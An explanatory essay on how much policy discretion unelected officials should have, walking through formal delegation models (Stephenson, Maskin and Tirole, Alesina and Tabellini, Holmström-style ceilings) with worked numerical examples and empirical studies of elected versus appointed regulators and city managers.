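# How Much Power Should Unelected Officials Have? The Theory of Limited Bureaucratic Discretion

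## Politicians, bureaucrats and the degrees of control between them

Bureaucratic discretion is the freedom of appointed officials to make policy choices that the law leaves open. Every modern government depends on it. A legislature can vote for cleaner air, but someone, usually an unelected official, still has to decide how many parts per million of a pollutant to allow. Democratic theorists have long asked how much power such officials should have. The obvious answer is as little as a government can manage with, because voters can dismiss politicians but not officials, so any decision that politicians leave to officials seems to be out of the voters' reach.

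Economists and political scientists have built several formal models of this problem in which voters do best when officials have some power and politicians keep the rest. The reasons for this result and the conditions under which it fails differ between models, but the underlying picture of government is much the same.

Voters choose politicians, who delegate decisions to appointed officials. In both relationships, a principal hands over decisions to an agent, who makes them on the principal's behalf. Politicians are therefore agents of the voters and principals of the officials. Magazinnik teaches this idea in the MIT course *Introduction to the American Political Process*, first with a manager and an employee and then with Congress and the bureaucracy. In each case the principal cannot watch the agent perfectly, because watching is expensive or impossible.

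Officials know things that politicians do not, and they may also want different things. The textbook chapter *Delegation* (2013) treats this as a trade-off for the legislature, because an expert agency can fit policy more closely to circumstances but may also steer it toward its own aims. Political scientists call this second problem bureaucratic drift. Either difficulty alone would be manageable, since a legislature could safely leave everything to experts who shared its aims exactly, and it could give exact orders to officials with different aims if it knew as much as they did.

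Voters' control over politicians is also imperfect. In the model in *The Unelected Hand?* (Lodato, Mavridis and Vaccari, 2024), voters see the final policy but not what the politician and the bureaucrat each proposed, so they cannot tell whom to blame for a bad one. Elected politicians themselves also stray from voters' wishes. *Optimal Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (Stephenson, 2008) argues for limited political control on that basis alone, without assuming that officials have any expertise.

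### Positions on a line

Most of these models place policies on a line, for example from left to right or from a lax safety standard to a strict one. The ideal point of a person or body is the policy it would choose if free to choose. An agency's bias is the distance between its ideal point and that of its principal or the voter.

Voters have many different ideal points, and the models usually represent the majority by the ideal point of the median voter, who has as many voters to the left as to the right. If five voters have ideal points at −4, −1, 0, 2 and 5, the median voter is at 0. The voters at −4, −1 and 0 prefer 0 to 1, and the voters at 0, 2 and 5 prefer 0 to −1. No other policy on the line can win a majority against 0 if each voter prefers whichever policy is nearer their ideal point.

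The models must also specify how much a player loses when policy misses their ideal point. They usually assume squared loss, so a miss of 1 means a loss of 1 and a miss of 2 means a loss of 4. Stephenson defends this with the example of a safety rule. Suppose that each life saved is worth 10 units and that saving n lives costs n² units, because society gives up its least valuable activities first. The best rule then saves five lives, for a net gain of 50 − 25 = 25. A rule that saves four or six lives yields 24, which is 1 less than the best rule, and one that saves three or seven yields 21, which is 4 less.

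Squared loss matters for shared power because it makes variation in policy harmful to the voter, even when the policy is right on average. The voter's average loss is the square of the gap between the average policy and the voter's ideal, plus the policy's variance, which is its average squared distance from its own average. If the voter's ideal is 0 and politicians choose −2 half the time and 2 the other half, their average policy matches the voter's ideal, but the voter's loss is always 4. An agency that always chooses 1 is biased, but the voter's loss is only 1.

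The result may be an artefact of the formula. Stephenson warns that the safety-rule argument is harder to make for policies whose costs and benefits do not come from diverting resources, and urges caution in applying the analysis to them. The wider literature seems less dependent on the formula. Bendor and Meirowitz (2004) show in *Spatial Models of Delegation* that surprisingly few of the literature's results depend on risk aversion, the dislike of uncertain outcomes that squared loss builds in.

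### Discretion, insulation and bureaucratic influence

"Some power" can mean at least three different things, and the models measure it in three ways.

Discretion is the range of policies that the law allows an agency to choose from. If the agency's ideal point is 3 and the law permits anything from −1 to 1, the agency chooses 1, the closest permitted policy. Discretion can vary from a single permitted policy, which gives politicians full control, to no limits, which gives the agency full autonomy. It is useful to politicians mainly because the agency will learn more about which policy is right after they have written the law; if they already knew, they could enact that policy themselves.

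Insulation is the cost to a politician of moving the agency's policy. It runs from 0, where moving the agency is free, to 1, where it is impossible. In Stephenson's model the politician is a president, and the cost is time, attention and political capital taken from other business. Writing s for insulation, moving the agency a distance d costs the president

(s / (1 − s)) × d².

Each further step costs more than the last, so the president stops partway. Minimising the sum of this cost and the president's own squared loss gives

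policy = (1 − s) × president's ideal point + s × agency's ideal point.

With the president at −1, the agency at 3 and s = 1/4, the policy is 0. The president has moved it three quarters of the way from 3 to −1, and at that point the gain and loss from another small step would be equal.

Bureaucratic influence, written λ, is the probability that the bureaucrat prevails when the bureaucrat and the politician disagree. If λ = 1/4, the bureaucrat wins one dispute in four. Lodato and colleagues assume that laws and norms outside the model set λ, and ask how voters fare as it changes.

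s and λ have different effects. With the president still at −1 and the agency at 3, insulation of 1/4 always produces a compromise at 0. Influence of 1/4 produces 3 in a quarter of cases and −1 in the rest. The average policy is again 0, but a voter at 0 has an average loss of (1/4 × 9) + (3/4 × 1) = 3, compared with no loss under the compromise.

### A spoils system and a central bank

In Lodato and colleagues' model, λ approaches 0 in a spoils system, where politicians appoint officials and keep full control over them, and approaches 1 for independent central bankers.

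For much of the nineteenth century, the United States ran a spoils system, in which friends and supporters were rewarded with government posts. According to the National Archives' *Pendleton Act (1883)*, the practice was in full force by the time Andrew Jackson won the presidency in 1828. The federal government then had about 20,000 employees; by 1884 it had over 130,000, and job seekers hounded each new president. After one of them assassinated President James Garfield, Congress passed the Pendleton Act, which introduced hiring by competitive examination and made it unlawful to fire or demote covered employees for political reasons. The Act at first covered only about 10 percent of the workforce. In the models' terms, it raised insulation without changing the range of decisions that officials could lawfully make.

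The European Central Bank (ECB), which runs monetary policy for the euro area, is at the other end. Under Article 130 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union*, neither the bank nor any member of its decision-making bodies may seek or take instructions from a government or any other body. The ECB's *Independence* page adds that members of the Executive Board serve a single eight-year term and can be removed only for incapacity or serious misconduct.

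Even so, the treaty limits the bank to a mandate of price stability. The ECB (2017) describes accountability as a necessary complement to independence, and its president attends quarterly hearings at the European Parliament. The ECB is therefore close to the top of the scale in insulation and influence but a good deal lower in discretion, since it chooses the means and not the goal. A real institution can score high on one measure and low on another, which is a reason for care when applying a result about λ or s to an actual agency.

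### The claim itself

Let z measure agency autonomy on a scale from 0 (full political control, where the elected politician's choice always becomes policy) to 1 (full agency autonomy, where the officials' choice always does). Let W(z) be the voter's expected welfare at z. The claim is that, under a given model's assumptions, W(z) is greater than both W(0) and W(1) for at least one z strictly between 0 and 1. Such a z is an intermediate optimum if no other value gives higher expected welfare.

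This is a weaker claim than "share power equally" or "a bit of independence always helps". The example with the president at −1 and the agency at 3 shows why. The table gives the squared losses at five levels of insulation, excluding the president's effort.

| Insulation s | Policy | Cost to voter at 0 | Cost to president at −1 | Cost to agency at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 16 |
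| 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 3/4 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 9 | 16 | 0 |

The voter does best at s = 1/4, and any setting above 0 and below 1/2 is better for the voter than either full political control or full autonomy. Splitting power equally, at s = 1/2, leaves the voter no better off than full political control, so knowing only that the best setting is intermediate is not enough to choose one that helps. At s = 3/4 the voter is four times worse off than under full political control, though still better off than under full autonomy.

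An intermediate degree of control is not always best. Stephenson explains that when the positions are known, the voter's preference depends on where everyone stands. In the table, the president and the agency are on opposite sides of the voter, so each can offset the other. If the president were at 1, between the voter and the agency, full political control would be best, because any increase in the president's influence would bring policy nearer to the voter. If the president were at 4, beyond the agency, full autonomy would be best, because presidential influence would only move policy further away. People who design institutions rarely know which of these cases they will face, so for them the argument depends on how widely presidents' positions vary from one side of the voter to the other.

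### When behaviour changes

Bureaucratic influence poses a harder problem. With the same president and agency, the voter's average loss at λ = 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1 is 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. Because the loss changes linearly with λ, no intermediate value can beat both 0 and 1 on a single decision as long as both sides propose the same policies whatever λ is. An intermediate value can do so only if λ also affects something else, such as what politicians propose or who wins the next election.

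Each model's prediction is an equilibrium, a plan for each player such that none could do better by changing theirs alone. When some players lack information, the equilibrium also depends on their beliefs. Lodato and colleagues use perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which requires players' beliefs to be consistent with how the others behave.

Suppose λ = 0 and half of all politicians are good, meaning they want what voters want. Good politicians always choose policy x, and bad ones choose it a quarter of the time. A voter who sees x should then estimate that the probability the politician is good is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.125), or 80 percent, and has reason to re-elect. But re-election after x gives bad politicians a motive to choose x too. If they all did, the voter would learn nothing from x and the estimate would fall back to 50 percent. In equilibrium, the voter's estimate is correct given how politicians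 act, and politicians choose the policy they prefer given how the voter will respond.

A change in λ can shift such a system from one kind of equilibrium to another. Lodato and colleagues find that in some cases, enough bureaucratic influence stops good politicians from pandering, which means choosing a policy they know is worse for voters to improve their chance of re-election. Voter welfare is then highest at a middle value of λ. In other numerical cases, welfare only rises or only falls as λ increases, and in some it is lowest at a middle value.

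### Whose optimum

In the table, the president's cost is lowest with no insulation, the agency's with complete insulation, and the voter's with one-quarter insulation. A level of insulation can therefore be called optimal only for a particular party.

Much of the older work on delegation takes the point of view of the principal, the boss who delegates. *Theories of Delegation in Political Science*, by Bendor, Glazer and Hammond, surveys models in which a boss and a subordinate pursue their own goals, and a main theme is when the boss will prefer to delegate. When the boss is a legislature, the answer describes what is good for legislators, and it applies to voters only as far as legislators want what voters want. Elections can themselves make their goals differ. In Fox and Jordan's model in *Delegation and accountability*, a politician weighs the electoral as well as the policy consequences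 of delegating, and delegating can give the politician plausible deniability. A legislature might delegate more power than voters would like to get that deniability.

Stephenson, like Lodato and colleagues, judges outcomes by the interests of the median voter or a single representative voter, which can differ from those of society as a whole. If three citizens have ideal points at 0, 0 and 6, the median is 0, but the average, 2, minimises the total squared loss (24, against 36 at 0). With a politician at 0 and an agency at 2, the median citizen wants full political control, but full agency autonomy minimises the total loss. Stephenson notes that the analysis of insulation works the same way if the policy that maximises total welfare replaces the median voter's ideal point. The best level of insulation, though, can be quite different.

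## Giving a whole task to a politician or to a bureaucrat

Who should hold a task outright is a simpler question than how far to insulate an agency. *The Politician and the Judge* (Maskin and Tirole, 2004) compares decisions made by voters in a referendum, by a politician who must then face re-election, and by a "judge" who stays in office whatever happens. Maskin and Tirole note that most of what holds for judges also holds for appointed bureaucrats whose tenure does not depend on their actions. The politician is therefore close to full political control, and the judge is close to full agency autonomy.

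### The politician and the judge

The model has two periods. In each, someone must choose between two actions, one of which is right for voters. Voters gain 1 from a right choice and nothing from a wrong one. They do not know which action is right, but they think that one of them, the popular action, is right with probability p, which is at least one half. p is lower for technical questions than for familiar ones. Officials know which action is right. An official shares the voters' preferences with probability π, also at least one half, and otherwise always prefers the wrong action. Voters cannot see which kind of official they have.

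In a referendum, voters pick the popular action in each of the two periods, so their total expected welfare is 2p. A judge doesn't face election and follows personal preference, which is right for voters with probability π, so their expected welfare is 2π. Voters therefore do better with a judge if p is below π.

A politician's choice depends on how much the politician wants to stay in office. Officials gain G from carrying out the action they prefer, which Maskin and Tirole think of as leaving a legacy, and R from holding office. A second term is worth G + R, discounted for the wait. Let δ be this discounted value divided by G. If δ is above 1, the politician always chooses the popular action in the first period, because voters re-elect only those who do. Voters then get p in the first period, as in a referendum. Since every politician makes the same choice, voters learn nothing about who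 shares their preferences, and the second-period decision is right with probability π. The total, p + π, lies between the 2p from referendums and the 2π from a bureaucrat, so a pandering politician is never the best of the three.

If δ is below 1, politicians follow their own preferences, so voters can learn about those preferences from their choices. Suppose p = 0.6 and π = 0.7. A politician chooses the popular action either because they share the voters' preferences and it is right (0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42) or because they do not share them and it is wrong (0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12). So 0.42 / 0.54, or 78 percent, of politicians who choose the popular action share the voters' preferences, compared with 61 percent of those who choose the unpopular one. A newcomer shares them with probability 70 percent, so voters keep a politician who made the popular choice and replace one who did not.

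First-period welfare is π, as with a judge. In the second period, voters get πp from the good politicians they kept, plus π from a newcomer whenever they replaced the incumbent. In this example they replace the incumbent 46 percent of the time, so second-period welfare is 0.42 + 0.46 × 0.7 = 0.742. Total welfare over the two periods is π[1 + π + 2p(1 − π)].

| Who decides | Expected welfare | p = 0.6, π = 0.7 |
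|---|---|---|
| Voters, by referendum | 2p | 1.2 |
| Judge | 2π | 1.4 |
| Politician who panders | p + π | 1.3 |
| Politician who does not pander | π[1 + π + 2p(1 − π)] | 1.44 |

The non-pandering politician beats the judge by only 0.04, and only because voters can remove some bad politicians, since elections do not improve the first decision here. If politicians valued office slightly more, enough to push δ above 1, this arrangement would go from the best in the table to worse than a judge.

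Raising the stakes has the opposite effect and can stop a politician from pandering. Suppose G and R are both 1 and officials discount a second term by 40 percent, so that it is worth 1.2 and the politician panders. If the first decision is whether to go to war, and carrying out the preferred action is worth 2 to the politician, δ falls from 1.2 to 0.6 and the pandering stops. Maskin and Tirole conclude that elected officials rather than judges should take the most important decisions, although a referendum may be better still.

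### Information, feedback and minorities

Officials in the basic model know the right action without cost. If learning it instead costs c, a judge will do so when (1 − p)G is greater than c, because the information matters only when the popular guess is wrong. A politician who shares the voters' preferences has less reason to learn it, since acting on the discovery that the popular action is wrong means losing office. The politician's limit is (1 − p)G(1 − δ). With p = 0.6, G = 1 and δ = 0.5, a judge will accept a cost of up to 0.4 and the politician only up to 0.2. Politicians also have a reason to spend money on opinion polls, which are wasteful in this model. Maskin and Tirole admit that the model probably exaggerates the case against elected officials, because it assumes that learning what the public believes tells the politician nothing about what is right. They still conclude that highly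 technical decisions suit judges or appointed bureaucrats.

Unelected officials usually have narrower powers because their choices don't help voters decide whom to keep in office, as a politician's do. Suppose a safe status quo is worth 0.71 to voters in each period. A judge's own choices are worth 0.70 on average, so voters should hold the judge to the status quo. The choices of a politician who does not pander are worth 0.72, so voters should let the politician depart from it.

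All this assumes that voters do not learn before the election whether the first decision was right. Let q be the probability that they do. When δ × q is above 1, there is an equilibrium in which even a politician with the wrong preferences makes the right choice in the first period, because the risk of being exposed and losing office is too great. Welfare is then 1 + π, or 1.7 in the example, well above the judge's 1.4. Maskin and Tirole call this forward-looking pandering, although here the pandering benefits voters. Fast feedback does not guarantee this outcome, since with δ = 4 and q = 0.3 there is also an equilibrium in which every politician makes the popular choice.

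With slower feedback, officials who share the voters' preferences act on them, and officials who do not share them still behave well some of the time. In the example, a bad official makes the right choice a third of the time when that choice is also popular. This raises first-period welfare from 0.70 to 0.76 and total welfare to at least 1.46. Anything that raises q therefore strengthens the case for elected officials, and Maskin and Tirole give the example of independent evaluation boards such as the US General Accounting Office. These boards have no decision-making power and are unelected, perhaps because a monitor who had to win votes would also pander.

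Analyzing minority rights requires a different model, because voters no longer all want the same thing. The majority wants action a, the minority wants b, and both groups know what they want. With probability x, a brings society a net gain, so the majority should prevail. Otherwise, a harms the minority so much that society loses overall. Suppose that 40 percent of officials side with the majority, 20 percent side with the minority, and 40 percent weigh the interests of both. Suppose also that the gain and the loss are both 1 and that politicians do not pander. Total welfare over two periods is then as follows.

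| Probability x that the majority should prevail | Referendum | Judge | Politician |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| 0.9 | 1.60 | 1.36 | 1.49 |

Judges do best when the minority is often right, because the majority votes out politicians who protect it. Referendums do best when the majority is nearly always right. Politicians do best in between, because they sometimes decide against the majority, but voters remove those who side with the minority whether or not it is right. In Maskin and Tirole's reading of the US Constitution, a case that touches a constitutional guarantee goes to federal courts because the guarantee is a sign that the majority is less likely to be right. Other decisions stay with elected officials.

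### Looking able and clearing a threshold

Maskin and Tirole's judge answers to nobody, but real agency heads usually care what others think of them, if only because they will want another job. Economists call this motive career concerns, and Alesina and Tabellini's *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007) bases its comparison on it. The politician and the bureaucrat in the paper are both accountable, and neither has views about policy, but they pursue different goals through the same observable result.

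That result is the sum of the policymaker's ability, effort and luck:

outcome = ability + effort + noise.

Ability and noise vary independently and follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions. The policymaker chooses effort before knowing either. Everyone else sees only the outcome.

The bureaucrat wants outsiders, such as future employers, to think well of their ability. When an outcome is one unit better than expected, outsiders credit part of the extra unit to ability and the rest to luck. The part credited to ability, the ability share, is the variance of ability divided by the sum of the variances of ability and luck. One more unit of effort therefore raises the bureaucrat's reputation by the ability share, and the bureaucrat works until the burden of a further unit equals that gain. In equilibrium outsiders foresee this effort and are not misled by it, but a bureaucrat who slacked would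 look less able than they are.

The politician wants re-election and gains nothing from doing better than it requires. Voters re-elect the politician if the outcome is at least what they would expect from a replacement of average ability who makes the usual effort. Extra effort helps only if it lifts the outcome over that threshold. It raises the chance of re-election at a rate, per unit of effort, equal to the height of the bell curve at its centre, which is 0.399 divided by the standard deviation of ability and noise combined. The politician works until the burden of one more unit of effort equals this number.

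If effort a costs a²/2, a further unit costs a, and the two conditions become

bureaucrat's effort = variance of ability / (variance of ability + variance of noise)

politician's effort = 0.399 / √(variance of ability + variance of noise).

| Variance of ability | Variance of noise | Bureaucrat's effort | Politician's effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
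| 1 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

In the first two rows, half the variation in outcomes comes from ability, so the bureaucrat works equally hard in both. The politician works about three times as hard in the second row, because outcomes cluster near the threshold and a little effort often decides the election. In the third row, policymakers differ a great deal in ability. Outcomes therefore reveal more about ability, which motivates the bureaucrat, but elections also depend more on ability, which discourages the politician. The fourth row has more noise, which discourages both.

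Alesina and Tabellini conclude that bureaucrats suit tasks where ability varies widely, which tend to be the difficult ones. This holds even if bureaucrats are no more able than politicians, as long as they care more about appearing able. The case for bureaucrats is stronger when professional peers evaluate them, because peers can judge technical work better than voters can.

The direction of these effects is more certain than the point at which one policymaker overtakes the other. Alesina and Tabellini set the values of a good reputation and of office both to 1 to simplify the algebra. If office were worth 2, the politician's effort in the first row would double to 0.56 and exceed the bureaucrat's. Alesina and Tabellini also concede that foreign policy fits their theory badly, because politicians nearly always run it even though it is difficult and the abilities it needs probably vary a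 lot.

### Several tasks at once

Part of Alesina and Tabellini's answer to the foreign policy puzzle is that nobody can write down the goals of foreign policy in advance. Their 2008 paper, *Bureaucrats or politicians?*, extends the comparison to several policy tasks. They find that politicians are preferable if voters' preferences are uncertain and flexibility is valuable, or if it is important to compensate losers or handle connected policies together. They find that bureaucrats are preferable if vested interests have a lot at stake, or if politicians would be short-sighted or tempted to break promises once people have relied on them (time inconsistency).

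*Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (Alesina and Tabellini 2004), the working paper behind both articles, analyzes the value of flexibility. It assumes that there are two goals and that voters learn which one they want only after writing the bureaucrat's mandate. The mandate must name a goal, and the bureaucrat puts all effort into it, since only results on that goal build a reputation. The politician can wait to learn which goal voters want. Suppose there is no noise, the standard deviation of ability is 0.5, and voters will want the first goal with probability 0.7. The bureaucrat's effort is 1, but voters benefit from it only 70 percent of the time, so it is worth 0.7 on average. The politician's effort is 0.8 and always goes to the right goal. If voters were 90 percent sure of the first goal, the bureaucrat would be the better choice. Most people agree in advance that a central bank should control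 inflation, but they cannot say what they will want from foreign policy in ten years.

Vested interests can offer bribes to both politicians and bureaucrats, but only politicians can take campaign contributions, which are legal and help them win elections. If courts are strong enough to deter bribery, an industry can still influence a politician through contributions but has no such hold on a bureaucrat. This is an argument for independent regulation of, say, electricity suppliers. If courts are weak, the industry can bribe both, and the bureaucrat's advantage disappears. Alesina and Tabellini therefore expect delegation to bureaucrats to help more in countries with good legal systems.

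The need to compensate losers is a reason to give the whole task to a politician. A new motorway benefits many people and hurts the owners of the land. A politician who needs votes from both groups will compensate the owners. A bureaucrat with a mandate to build the best motorway will build it efficiently and pay them nothing, because compensating them is not part of how the work is judged. But the politician has weaker incentives, because re-election depends on success in two tasks that need different abilities, and hard work on one may be wasted if the other goes badly.

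### Why politicians keep redistribution

A bureaucrat can also divide money among voters, and Alesina and Tabellini (2007) give an argument for allowing this. Suppose that a policymaker produces a budget surplus and shares it among three voters, who expect a surplus of 6. A politician, who needs only two votes, splits the surplus equally between two voters and gives the third nothing. If those two are confident that this will continue but have no idea whom a challenger would favour, they expect 2 each from the challenger and will re-elect the incumbent as long as the surplus is at least 4. The politician can win with a surplus a third smaller than voters expect, and so works less hard.

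A bureaucrat told to share equally works as hard as before, and nobody risks ending up in the minority. Voters who could choose before knowing which group they would belong to would prefer the bureaucrat's equal shares. If nobody can make the bureaucrat share fairly, voters who dislike risk may prefer the politician, who at least always pays two out of three. The politician's slack also depends on voters knowing less about the challenger's plans than about the incumbent's. If the two favoured voters were sure that the challenger would favour them too, they would demand as much from the incumbent as in the simple case.

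Alesina and Tabellini cite a study by Stuti Khemani of two Indian bodies that distribute money to the states as evidence that bureaucrats can handle redistribution. The independent Finance Commission followed stated aims of equity more closely than the Planning Commission, which included politicians. Independent bodies of this kind are rare. The model's explanation is that politicians usually decide what to delegate, and they hold on to redistribution because it keeps them in office.

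Alesina and Tabellini (2005), in *Why Do Politicians Delegate?*, apply the same logic to other tasks. If voters are indifferent to risk, an incumbent wins half the time whichever tasks the incumbent delegates, because voters who dislike the choice gain nothing by electing a challenger who would make the same one. The incumbent is therefore free to keep tasks that bring perks or campaign money and hand over those that take hard work. If voters dislike risk, the incumbent has a further reason to hand over tasks that may go wrong, since voters punish bad luck more than they reward good luck. For example, politicians can blame a central bank for a recession. Politicians may therefore delegate quite different tasks from the ones voters would want them to.

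### Electricity prices and town hall jobs

Some American states elect the commissioners who regulate utilities and others let politicians appoint them, so the two systems can be compared. In *Elected Versus Appointed Regulators*, Besley and Coate (2003) point out that a voter has one vote for a governor or legislator but cares about many issues. Few people choose a governor for their views on electricity prices, but utility companies care about those prices. A politician who will appoint the regulator can therefore side with the industry and lose few votes. An election for regulator is only about regulation, so parties have reason to put up candidates who favour consumers.

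Besley (2002), in *Elected versus Appointed Regulators*, summarises results from an earlier version of the study. It compared average electricity prices in 40 states that did not change how they chose regulators between 1960 and 1997, allowing for differences in costs, incomes and population. Households in states with elected regulators paid about $60 a year less, at 1992 prices, and these states were less likely to pass on changes in costs. Earlier studies had mostly compared states in a single year, and a 1984 review of them concluded that the method of selection probably made little difference to the average customer.

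States with elected regulators have cheaper electricity, but this doesn't clearly show that elected regulators serve voters better. Those states also had more power cuts between 1984 and 1997, which suggests that low prices may have discouraged investment in the network. Alesina and Tabellini think this would fit their view that elected officials are short-sighted. Maskin and Tirole cite the same price difference alongside evidence that elected judges pander. Besley warns that economists don't understand well why some states elect regulators and others appoint them, and whatever leads a state to choose elections may also affect its prices.

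The evidence on regulators also doesn't test the claim that independent bureaucrats resist lobbies better than politicians do. In Besley and Coate's account, appointed regulators are friendly to industry because the politicians who choose them are, whereas Alesina and Tabellini's bureaucrat takes no direction from politicians.

City government provides evidence closer to their model. Some American cities and counties elect a mayor or other chief executive, while in others an elected council appoints a professional manager. Both kinds of executive control hiring. In *Politicians, Bureaucrats and Targeted Redistribution*, Enikolopov (2010) measures patronage, or jobs given in return for political support, by the number of public employees. Public jobs tend to pay more than similar private ones, so an unnecessary job is a gift to the person who gets it. An appointed manager could use such gifts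 to help friendly council members, but that would harm the reputation for efficiency the manager needs to get the next job. Of the 123 former managers whose next job Enikolopov could trace, more than 90 percent stayed in the public sector, compared with 32 percent of 69 former mayors.

The main sample covers 1,546 local governments with more than 30,000 inhabitants, in 1987, 1997 and 2002. Those with elected executives had 5 to 7 percent more full-time employees than those with appointed executives, after adjusting for population, income, total spending and other differences. Switching from an appointed to an elected executive was associated with a 9 percent increase. The opposite switch was not associated with a significant change, perhaps because public employees are hard to dismiss.

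Elected mayors might run cities differently for other reasons, so Enikolopov looked for patterns that only patronage would produce. Yearly data on 196 cities show that the employment gap grows by 2 to 4 percent in election years. There are no such differences in part-time employment, and part-time employees are less dependable supporters because they are easier to dismiss. Contracting out a service reduced total employment under appointed managers but not under elected executives, because other departments hired more people.

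The most direct evidence on career concerns comes from age, since younger managers have more of a career to protect. Among 352 appointed managers, those ten years older had 7 percent more full-time employees, while age made no difference among 270 elected mayors. This pattern is harder to explain by differences between the cities that choose each system, though older managers may also differ from younger ones in other ways. Enikolopov acknowledges that the study cannot fully account for why places choose one system or the other.

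Electing regulators seems to reduce industry's influence on an issue that voters would otherwise ignore, while appointing city managers seems to reduce the use of public jobs to win votes. Enikolopov suggests choosing between election and appointment according to which problem is worse in each case.

### Between the two ends

Almost all of this work compares giving a whole task to a bureaucrat with giving it to a politician. Alesina and Tabellini say that their model does not allow joint control or checks and balances between the two. These comparisons give voters' welfare only at full political control and full agency autonomy, so they cannot show whether it is highest somewhere in between.

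They do suggest one way to combine the two. A politician who can see what voters want could set the bureaucrat's goal, and the bureaucrat could choose the means. The goal could then change as voters' wishes change, unlike a fixed mandate, and the bureaucrat would still have stronger incentives in technical work. The British government does something similar when it sets an inflation target and leaves interest rates to the Bank of England.

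Maskin and Tirole also look for the best rule of any kind that bases an official's future on the first decision. One such rule is a hybrid in which a politician makes the first decision, and voters who then reject the politician make the second themselves by referendum. The hybrid helps when voters are slightly more likely to be right (p) than officials are to share their interests (π). With p = 0.75 and π = 0.7, expected welfare is 1.4 under a judge, 1.5 under a referendum, 1.505 under a non-pandering politician and 1.525 under the hybrid.

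They also show that a lottery over re-election can stop politicians from pandering. Suppose a politician who makes the popular choice is re-elected with probability 1/δ, and one who does not is always replaced. Re-election is then just uncertain enough that the politician no longer gains by pandering. If δ = 1.25, the politician keeps office four times in five after a popular choice. With p = 0.6 and π = 0.7, welfare is 1.43, compared with 1.4 for a judge and 1.3 for a politician who faces an ordinary election, so partial accountability does better than either full accountability or none. But the constitution would have to enforce the lottery, because after a popular choice voters think better of the politician than of any newcomer and would always choose re-election. The lottery also changes only the official's job security, and one person still makes each decision alone.

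## Letting an agency choose only within limits

A law can also split a single decision by having politicians set a range and officials choose a policy within it. *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers* (Epstein and O'Halloran 1999) gives an example in which Congress lets an agency set farm price supports anywhere between 60 and 90 percent of parity, a benchmark price meant to protect farmers' buying power. The economist Bengt Holmström began the formal study of such limits in 1977. In his model, the principal cannot base the agent's pay on the agent's decisions, as is the case with most public officials, so the principal can only restrict the agent's options.

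### The best ceiling

Let t be the best policy for the legislature, which is the principal. t is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and only the agency observes it. The agency wants t + b, where b > 0 is its bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen policy and the one it wants. The legislature sets a ceiling c, and the agency chooses t + b if that is no higher than c, and c otherwise. A floor would be useless because the agency never wants a policy below t.

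There are two cases to add up:

- If t is below c − b, the agency gets its way and the legislature loses b². This happens with probability c − b.
- If t is above c − b, policy stops at c and the legislature loses (c − t)². Integrating this from t = c − b to t = 1 gives [b³ + (1 − c)³] / 3.

The expected loss is therefore

L(c) = b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³] / 3.

If the legislature raises the ceiling slightly, the loss changes at the rate b² − (1 − c)². While 1 − c is larger than b, this rate is negative and a higher ceiling helps. Once 1 − c is smaller than b, a higher ceiling hurts. The best ceiling is therefore

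c = 1 − b,

and putting this back into L(c) gives

b²(1 − 2b) + (2/3)b³ = b² − (4/3)b³.

The ceiling affects policy only when the agency wants to exceed it. Policy then equals the ceiling, so the best ceiling is the average of the right policies in those cases. With b = 0.25, the best ceiling is 0.75, because the agency wants to exceed it whenever t is above 0.5, and the average of t from 0.5 to 1 is 0.75.

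At b = 0.25, the legislature's expected loss under the ceiling is 0.0625 − 0.0208, or about 0.042. Under full discretion, policy is always 0.25 too high and the loss is 0.0625. With no discretion, the legislature fixes policy at 0.5 and its expected loss is the variance of t, which is 1/12, or about 0.083. The ceiling reduces the expected loss by a third compared with full discretion and by half compared with no discretion.

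| Bias b | Best ceiling | Loss with best ceiling | Loss with full discretion | Loss with no discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.083 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.042 | 0.0625 | 0.083 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.075 | 0.160 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

An unbiased agency has a ceiling of 1, the highest policy it could ever want, so it has full discretion. At b = 0.5 the ceiling is 0.5, the lowest policy the agency could ever want, so the agency always chooses the ceiling and has no discretion left. If b is larger, the legislature keeps policy at 0.5. For every bias strictly between 0 and 0.5, the legislature does better with limited discretion than with full discretion or none. This is an intermediate optimum as defined earlier, with the legislature in the voter's place.

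The result depends on the legislature keeping its promise to accept any choice within the limits. Suppose b = 0.25 and the agency chooses 0.5. The legislature can infer that t is 0.25 and would prefer to cut the policy to 0.25. But an agency that expected this would ask for more, and its choice would no longer reveal t. *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) shows that if the decision-maker can ignore the advice it hears, its expected loss is b(1 − b)/3 even with the best neutral mediator. At b = 0.25 that is 0.0625, the same as under full discretion and 50% more than under a binding ceiling.

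Goltsman and colleagues also prove that no lottery over policies can beat the simple ceiling in this setting. The risk of a bad draw could discourage the agency from exaggerating, but the extra variation in policy would hurt the legislature more than the reduced exaggeration would help it.

### A status quo and a permitted departure

Epstein and O'Halloran describe the limit as a permitted departure from a status quo written into the law. This suits legislation better than a bare ceiling, because a statute usually sets a policy and limits how far officials may move from it. In the example, the legislature could enact a status quo of 0.5 and allow a departure of 0.25 in either direction, so the agency could choose anything from 0.25 to 0.75. An agency with a bias of 0.25 never wants less than 0.25, so the outcomes are the same as under the ceiling of 0.75.

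Let R be the furthest that the right policy can lie from the status quo, which is 0.5 here, and let b be the agency's bias. The legislature should let the agency depart from the status quo by at most R − b, so the agency should get more room when the legislature is more uncertain and less when the agency is more biased.

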